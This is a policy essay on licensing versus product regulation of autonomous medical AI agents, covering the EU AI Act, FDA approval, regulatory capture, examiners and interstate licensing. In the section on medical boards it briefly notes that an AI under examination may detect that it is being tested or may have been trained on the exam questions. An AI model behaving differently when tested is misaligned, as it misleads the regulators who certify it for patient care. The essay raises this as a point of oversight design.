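The premise is right about the older kind of product review, but it doesn't give licensing much of an advantage. A license for primary care would also rest on a sample of cases, and AI's uneven abilities make any sample less reliable, whoever sets the test. A product regulator can require an examination, a supervised trial and a yearly recheck as conditions of sale.

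### Europe's product rules

The EU has applied the product approach to AI in general. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the AI Act's assessment system as modeled on earlier European product-safety law. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as triaging emergency patients or deciding who gets credit.

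The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, and document how it works. It must also design the system to keep logs and to let people oversee it effectively. After sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The organization that uses the system also has duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

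However, the duties have not started yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed that most of the duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, as part of a plan to simplify medical device law.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the act suits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a clear role. A general office agent that can book travel one day and screen job applicants the next breaks all of these assumptions, and it may not count as high-risk if its provider never intended it for a listed purpose. The criticism is weaker for an agent that renews prescriptions for 30 drugs at 11 clinics,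 but effective human oversight is still difficult to arrange when the agent handles 4,800 renewals an hour.

Compensation comes under a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect or the link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove, and can order the company to disclose evidence. The maker also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

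The directive is more generous to patients than the Cicero act. It doesn't let countries cap the total damages for injuries from one faulty design, as the old directive did, and it has no gentler rules for a company's first two years. Patients can claim up to 25 years later for some injuries that are slow to appear. But free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so a patient who takes advice from a model on her own laptop may have nobody to sue.

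### How the two approaches compare

The table compares FDA product approval with the kind of license described earlier, which names a company, a version of its agent and a permitted use.

| | Product approval | License |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A design, including every copy of it | A company, a version and the places where it may run |
| Breadth | The uses the maker has listed and supported | The functions, patients and level of autonomy that the license lists |
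| Updates | The maker tests them, and the regulator reviews significant ones | The licensee retests, and the regulator repeats some supervision |
| Evidence | Tests against a set target, sometimes with a clinical trial | An examination, supervised cases and a local record |
| Sanctions | Recalls, seizures, court orders, fines and prosecution | Probation, restrictions, suspension and revocation |
| Cost | One national review, plus any trials | Potentially 50 applications, plus insurance and supervision |

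The FDA's fees are a small part of the cost. In the 2026 fiscal year it charged about $26,000 to review a 510(k) and $174,000 for a De Novo request, with discounts for small companies. A trial like the one for the eye test costs far more, but a state that demanded good evidence for a license would have to require something similar. The product approach at least lets a company pay for such a trial once.

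Product law can also deter individuals by threatening them with prosecution. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. Under that ruling, executives can be guilty of a crime if they failed to prevent a violation of federal food, drug and device law that they had the power to prevent, even if they had no part in it. Prosecutors rarely bring such cases, but the threat puts individual executives at personal risk, which revoking a company's license may not do.

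Product regulation is weaker at catching problems in individual clinics. The FDA approves a device for sale but doesn't check whether allergy records load properly at each clinic that uses it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Licensing lets a regulator restrict one careless operator, whereas a recall affects every clinic that uses the product, including those where it works perfectly.

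Approval also does little about products that never go through it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, says most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". General chatbots don't fall under the FDA's authority. The AMA has asked Congress to require FDA review when a chatbot's answers amount to clinical care, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026). That rule would require deciding where information ends and care begins, a question the states already face.

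The FDA's TEMPO pilot makes an exception for some companies, letting them collect data from real use without first getting authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Can a state call an AI a provider and avoid device law?

States decide who may practice medicine, while federal law governs medical devices. The Class A license in the Cicero Institute's act is meant to use this division by covering services that don't rely on FDA clearance. If this works, a company could avoid FDA clearance by getting a state to classify it as a provider.

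Congress has told the FDA not to interfere with practitioners who prescribe or use legally marketed devices for their own patients. A company whose agent questions patients and prescribes for them could argue that it sells care, just as a clinic does. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

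The argument will probably fail for an agent that diagnoses or treats, because the federal definition of a device depends on its purpose, and a state cannot change that definition. In addition, the protection for practitioners covers only devices that are already legal to sell.

A Colorado stem cell clinic argued that its treatment was the practice of medicine, which only the state could regulate. The clinic took cells from patients' bone marrow, grew them in a laboratory and injected them back. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the FDA could regulate the cell mixture as a drug. A company that makes an autonomous agent would have a harder time claiming that no product was involved, because the clinic at least had licensed doctors treating each patient.

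The FDA might still choose not to act. But a state can waive only its own rules, as Utah did for Doctronic, so a company in this position depends on federal officials not enforcing theirs. A new administration could start enforcing them after the company had taken on 60,000 patients, which leaves investors with little of the legal certainty that the Cicero Institute promises them.

FDA clearance doesn't give software permission to practice medicine, and McGuireWoods expects state practice rules to keep clinical AI in a supporting role. But federal law bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that differ from the federal ones or add to them. The Supreme Court has applied this bar strictly to devices that went through full premarket approval and much less strictly to those cleared through a 510(k). A state that set its own accuracy benchmark for a Class III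 agent might therefore lose in court, while the same benchmark for a 510(k) device would be more likely to survive.

Federal law requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law" before a pharmacist can dispense most prescription drugs. This may be why Doctronic's agreement with Utah still involves doctors as named prescribers. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as such a practitioner if a state statute authorized it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the AI.

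Under this bill, an AI could prescribe drugs only with both federal and state approval. But the bill sets almost no standard for how well the AI must perform. A 510(k) clearance would satisfy the federal condition, and UpDoc obtained one without clinical testing. The bill will expire if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Approving the system and licensing its operator

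Medicine already has combined systems that are more detailed than the bill. A mammography machine needs FDA authorization, but a good machine can still produce bad images in a badly run clinic, so Congress passed a law in 1992 requiring clinics to be certified too. An accrediting body reviews a sample of the clinic's images, a physicist checks the equipment every year, and inspectors visit. Doctors who interpret the images must read at least 960 mammograms every two years.

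The FDA authorizes laboratory tests and also grades how hard they are to perform. A pharmacy can run a simple flu test with a basic certificate, but a complicated genetic test needs a laboratory with qualified staff and regular inspections.

AI agents could have similar grades. A clinic might need only a basic certificate to use an agent that renews prescriptions for a short list of drugs under fixed rules. The operator of an agent that diagnoses patients and starts them on new drugs might need doctors on call, local testing and a system for following up with patients.

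For the blood-pressure agent, the division could look like this:

- The FDA approves version 4.2 to renew 30 drugs for adults, reviews major updates, and can order a recall in every state.
- The state licenses the company that operates it. The license covers insurance, deadlines for handovers to a doctor, records, and a plan for patients if the service stops.
- Each clinic tests the agent on its own records before turning it on, and can turn it off.

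If the base model misses kidney failure in certain patients, the fault is in the product, and the FDA should deal with it nationally. If one operator lets handovers wait all weekend, its state can restrict that operator without affecting others. The state's legal position would also be stronger, because it would be regulating how a company provides care and leaving the accuracy of the device to the FDA.

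Some faults would not clearly belong to either the FDA or the state. If a laboratory starts reporting kidney function in different units, the FDA might blame the clinic for not warning its supplier, while the state might blame the software for not rejecting an impossible number. Each could then wait for the other to act. Sending a single incident report to both regulators would help, as would a rule letting either order an immediate pause while they work out which of them should handle the fault.

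Hunt and colleagues suggest that state medical boards or a similar body license a general-purpose model for one task. The developer would fix the instructions, the inputs and the form of the answers, then show that this "bundle" performs the task well. The bundle would assist a doctor, much as a physician assistant does, and its creator would be liable for its performance.

They tried the idea on the eye test, using stored photographs and models that are now very old. With the threshold set to catch most cases, GPT-4o found 88% of the diseased eyes and correctly cleared 63% of the others, a specificity well below that in the 2018 trial. Today's models may do much better. But software that looks for disease in retinal photographs is a device under federal law, so a state license would not replace FDA authorization unless Congress changed the law.

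Hunt and colleagues also see a drawback in their own proposal. A licensing body would probably accept AI that matched the average clinician, so patients would get a cheaper substitute for a doctor instead of something better. A combined system could avoid this if the FDA, as the device regulator, set the accuracy target and didn't use the median clinician as its standard.

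## Who would set the standards and run the examinations

Whoever sets an AI agent's accuracy target and judges whether the agent has met it largely decides how safe the agent has to be. In medicine, doctors mostly set the standards and judge whether other doctors meet them. The argument for licensing AI depends on this arrangement working and on licensing controlling professional judgment well, which many economists doubt after decades of research on licensed occupations.

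### What licensing does to quality and prices

Most research on whether licensing improves quality compares states with stricter and looser rules for the same occupation. Of the 12 studies the Obama White House reviewed in *Occupational Licensing* (2015), only two linked stricter licensing to better quality.

In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Kleiner and Kudrle compared the teeth of several hundred Air Force recruits who had grown up under different states' rules for dentists. Recruits from strict states did not have healthier teeth, but dental care in the strictest states cost about 11% more.

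*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) studied laws on what nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe) may do without a doctor. Tighter laws raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3% to 16%, lowered nurse practitioners' pay and raised doctors' pay. Infant deaths and malpractice premiums didn't change, but one checkup rarely prevents a death, so the study could have missed a modest gain in quality.

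Licensing also reduces the supply of workers. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, Blair and Chung (2019) compared counties on either side of state borders and found a reduction of 17% to 27%. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) estimate that customers value licensed work more highly, by enough to offset about 80% of the higher prices, but that workers and customers together still lose the equivalent of 12% of the value the occupation creates.

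The best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery. States and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared death rates before and after licensing and found that it reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%.

Longer training can matter too. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied emergency departments at veterans' hospitals where nurse practitioners worked without supervision. Which professional a patient saw depended partly on who was on duty. Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11% longer than those who saw a doctor and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions over the next month. But the type of license was only a rough guide to skill, since a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be better than a randomly chosen doctor 38%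 of the time.

None of this research shows what would happen if anyone could perform surgery, because every state licenses surgeons. The midwife study comes closest, since it compares licensing with no licensing, and it found a clear benefit. Most of the disappointing results come from studies of stricter requirements for an existing license, or of occupations that some states don't license.

Licensing is less effective at dealing with weak doctors after they qualify. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, Studdert and colleagues (2016) found that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid claims over ten years. Some of these doctors were probably unlucky or worked in risky specialties. But the same team later found that more than 90% of doctors with at least five paid claims were still practicing.

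The premise that licensing controls people's judgment is only partly true. A basic standard can keep out dangerous practitioners, but extra entry requirements often raise prices without making anyone safer. This is a reason to base an AI license on measured performance rather than on a long list of qualifications the company must hold.

### Friedman's objection

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman explained the extra requirements by pointing out that the people who lobby for licensing are usually members of the occupation, not customers whom a bad practitioner has cheated. Members gain a lot from having fewer competitors, while each customer loses only a little. Friedman concluded that states should stop licensing even doctors. He preferred voluntary certification, which lets customers choose a qualified practitioner but doesn't stop them from choosing someone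 cheaper.

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) uses a model to show that a minimum standard can make everyone better off when customers can't judge quality, because good practitioners otherwise leave a market that pays them no more than bad ones. But in the same model, a profession that chooses its own standard tends to set it too high.

North Carolina's dental board shows how a profession can use its licensing board against competitors. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When people without dental licenses began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices rather than injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and others to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by practicing members of the profession has no immunity from antitrust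 law unless the state actively supervises it. A medical board controlled by practicing doctors might face a similar lawsuit if it shut down AI prescribing without state supervision.

### Capture by doctors and by developers

A regulator is "captured" when the industry it regulates effectively controls it. Two industries have a reason to try to capture a regulator of AI agents. STAT reported in October 2026 that lobbyists and trade groups were fighting to shape how states regulate medical AI. Nonalgorithmic cites that report and predicts that licensing bills will reach more legislatures in 2027.

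Doctors could lose work to the agents. An AMA survey of state and specialty medical societies found that 89% considered scope of practice a top legislative priority for 2026, more than any other issue. The societies mostly want to stop nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others from doing more without a doctor, but AI is an obvious addition to the list. So much money is at stake because, as Lauri Lovén (2026) explains in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, the limited number of license holders keeps the price of professional judgment high, while AI makes that judgment very cheap to produce.

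The AMA's stated reason is patient safety. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Doctors aren't hostile to AI in general. According to Medical Economics, 72% of them used it in their practice in 2026, up from 48% a year earlier. But they may well view AI more favorably as an assistant than as a replacement. The AMA also wants to shield doctors from liability for AI's errors while keeping their authority, which gives people reason to question its motives.

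On the other hand, the emergency department study suggests that a fight over scope can be about a real difference in care. A regulator can also measure whether AI does better or worse than a doctor. Axios describes an opinion piece in JAMA arguing that autonomous AI will soon be better at many medical tasks, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. If that proved true for prescription renewals, requiring a doctor's approval would harm patients as well as cost them money.

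The Cicero Institute's two-thirds rule, meant to stop doctors from blocking AI, lets any four of the board's nine members block a restriction. Even if the clinicians and the public member all supported one, they would need a vote from one of the other four members, who may come from health technology. The membership clause sets conditions for the clinicians' licenses and experience but doesn't require the technology experts to be independent of AI companies.

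The institute can reply that an ordinary majority would let clinicians restrict their competitors with one extra vote. Its rule would also protect small AI companies, because it covers new barriers to market entry, which a large developer might otherwise request. And the governor can replace any member at any time, so a determined governor could still get a restriction passed. But the rule treats a mistaken restriction as much worse than a mistaken permission. When evidence of harm is incomplete, as it usually is early on, four votes can block a restriction and leave patients exposed to that harm.

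A simple majority would be fairer, with practicing doctors and people who have a financial interest in AI companies both in the minority. The division would still have to publish its evidence for any restriction, which addresses the institute's main worry without giving either side a veto.

#### Large developers and small ones

Developers can also capture a regulator by getting it to adopt strict rules. Suppose an examination and supervised trial cost $5 million a year. For the blood-pressure agent, with 240,000 renewals a year, that is about $21 per renewal. A rival with 100 times as many renewals would pay 21 cents per renewal. The larger company might then support strict rules or even ask for stricter ones. *Beyond the Algorithm*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that health AI regulation is already raising barriers to entry and concentrating the market.

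According to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*, AI health companies are lobbying federal officials for one national license because, they argue, state-by-state approval slows innovation. A single application would suit large companies, but it could help startups even more, since they can't afford lawyers in all 50 states. Whether the national standard is serious matters more than which companies it helps. Alon Bergman told Penn LDI that he accepts federal law overriding state law, but "only when it comes with a real federal standard".

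A regulator could limit large companies' advantage by charging fees in proportion to patient numbers and letting new companies start small. A company whose agent has 500 patients doesn't need to prove that the agent's error rate is below one in 100,000.

### Four possible examiners

An examiner needs the skill to test the agent, access to the system that will treat patients, and independence from anyone with an interest in the result.

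| Examiner | Technical skill | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing medical boards | Good on medicine, poor on software | Often limited, since their powers mainly cover people | Independent of developers, but many members' colleagues compete with AI |
| A new state board | Could cover both, if the state can afford it | Could be a condition of the license | Depends on who appoints it and whose fees pay for it |
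| A federal office | Could support one large, specialized team | The strongest, if Congress provides for it | Exposed to national lobbying and changes of administration |
| Private certifiers | Can pay experts the most | Depends on the contract with the applicant | Weak if the applicant chooses and pays them |

#### Medical boards

Utah's medical board argued that it was "best positioned" when it objected to the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Doctors know what a safe prescription renewal looks like. But examining an AI system also means checking whether it detects when it is being tested, whether its developer has trained it on the exam questions, and whether a new version behaves differently. Medical boards have never had to do any of this.

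Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, who all edit JAMA journals, raised this problem in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial that accompanied Bressman and colleagues' proposal. They like the basic idea because generative AI makes humanlike mistakes, such as lapses of judgment, and licensing would allow continuous evaluation. They think existing rules are adequate for many single-purpose tools. Medical boards are well placed to license clinicians, they write, but it "remains to be seen" whether anyone can build a similar system with the expertise that AI requires.

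In their editorial, Rittenberg and colleagues also doubt that licensing would be enough on its own. They expect some central regulation to remain necessary, because somebody has to assess each model's potential for harm before it reaches patients. They call it a "thorny" question who would oversee an AI's treatment decisions and who would be liable for its errors. If a board passes an agent that nobody has agreed to answer for, the good examination result may make hospitals less careful.

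The FSMB set up its 2026 workgroup partly to make sure boards have the tools to oversee AI. State boards all rely on the USMLE instead of writing their own examinations for doctors. They could likewise accept the results of one national AI examination, so not every board would need engineers. The boards could then concentrate on what they know, such as which tasks are safe to hand over and how to handle complaints.

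#### A new state board

A new board could hire both doctors and engineers, but 50 boards would compete for the same few experts, and AI companies would offer those experts far more money. The Cicero act would also make its regulator depend financially on the companies it licenses, because their fees are meant to cover the cost of oversight and the legislature's initial funding must end once they do.

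The USMLE depends on candidates' fees too, but it has tens of thousands of candidates a year and can fail any one of them with almost no effect on its revenue. If a state funded a $2 million annual AI oversight budget through equal fees from eight licensed companies, each would pay $250,000, and revoking one license would cost the regulator an eighth of its budget. Public funding or a national pool of fees from all the states would avoid this problem.

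#### A federal office

A federal office could afford a proper team, because it would test each system once for the whole country. It could also insist on running a copy of the system on its own machines. But it would need a new law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that agencies would need new powers from Congress to approve the release of advanced AI models. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it takes on an issue of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also warn that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could reduce the delay by setting the required standard in law and letting the office change the test questions at any time.

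A single examiner would have the same weakness as a single model. If it overlooked a dangerous fault, no other examiner could catch it. Requiring a small second test by a different team, with its own questions, would reduce that risk at little cost.

#### Private certifiers

Private certifiers can hire good people quickly, but they have a reason to please whoever pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of this incentive in an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%,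 and these factories also polluted less.

This evidence comes from a very different industry, but the remedy would transfer easily. An AI company could pay into a fund, and the regulator could pick the laboratory. The certifiers wouldn't have to be public employees. *Association Between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared about 4,400 hospitals, some accredited by private organizations and the others reviewed by state inspectors. The 30-day death rate was 10.2% at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the state-reviewed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

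Ownership of private laboratories is also a concern. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that includes Microsoft and Google, proposed a network of private laboratories to test medical AI. In 2024, some Republicans in Congress objected that companies would have influence over the testing of their competitors' products.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that lacks staff may also let the manufacturer do some of the checking. The FAA has done this for decades, and about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did certification work for the agency. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself. Flying became much safer over those decades, so delegation can work.

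It failed badly with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn about the aircraft didn't hear about this expansion, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

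Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present the changes as minor. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

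Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over the choice of its representatives inside manufacturers and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate. The developer knows its model best, already runs hundreds of tests and usually hosts the system on its own computers. The regulator should use the developer's tests, since that saves a lot of work. But the developer's employees shouldn't decide whether a change is important enough to report, because a decision like that kept MCAS's expansion from the people who needed to know about it. The regulator should receive every test result, including the bad ones, and repeat a random sample of the tests itself. It also needs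 at least a few people who could have designed the tests, because staff who don't understand the system won't know which results are missing.

### Choosing the easiest state

If states license AI agents separately, their standards will differ. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that more than 280 bills on AI in health care appeared in state legislatures in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that nobody yet knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis.

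Making a company qualify again in every state is wasteful, because the software is identical in each. The Cicero act would therefore require a state to license any company that already has an unrestricted license for substantially similar services in another state. The company would skip the two-year provisional stage. The state could refuse if the other state's rules were "materially less protective" of patients, if the company faced disciplinary action, or if it wanted a wider scope than its existing license allowed.

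The exception for less protective rules is a useful safeguard, but it only covers differences between laws, not differences in how well officials apply them. Two states could have the same act, and one might examine agents carefully while the other let applications sit until applicants automatically received provisional licenses. To refuse those licenses, the careful state would also have to show that the other's system was worse, and a company could challenge the refusal in court.

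States might compete to be lenient, too. The Cicero Institute tells legislators that companies will move to states that adopt its act, bringing jobs and investment. Something similar happened with credit cards after the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a national bank could charge customers in other states whatever interest the bank's home state permitted. South Dakota soon removed its limits, and Citibank moved its card business there. Borrowers across the country then paid rates their own states' legislators had never approved.

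Even if every state is equally strict, a company can benefit from trying many of them. If a dangerous agent has a chance $f$ of passing any one state's examination by mistake, and the company applies to $k$ states, the chance that it passes at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If the states make independent mistakes, an unfit agent with a 10% chance of passing in each of 20 states has an 88% chance of passing in at least one. Using the same questions in every state would make repeated applications less useful to the company, but the states would also tend to miss the same faults. A shared register of every application, including failed and withdrawn ones, would let each state see what earlier ones had found.

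The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact prevents most of this for doctors. More than 40 states belong to it, and it gives qualified doctors a faster way to get a separate license in each state. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that expanding the compact is still on medical societies' agenda. Doctors can't start in the most lenient state, because their first license must come from a state where they live, do at least a quarter of their work, have an employer or pay tax as a resident. They must also meet common requirements on examinations, board certification and disciplinary history. If the home state revokes a doctor's license, the doctor's other licenses under the compact also stop being valid.

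An AI company has no home in this sense, since it can open an office wherever the rules suit it. States could instead agree on one hidden examination and a minimum number of supervised cases, and recognize only licenses that meet both. Each state could still restrict an agent locally, because a clinic in Idaho may have different records and patients from the clinic where the agent qualified. A suspension for a software fault should apply in every state at once, since the same version would be running in all of them.
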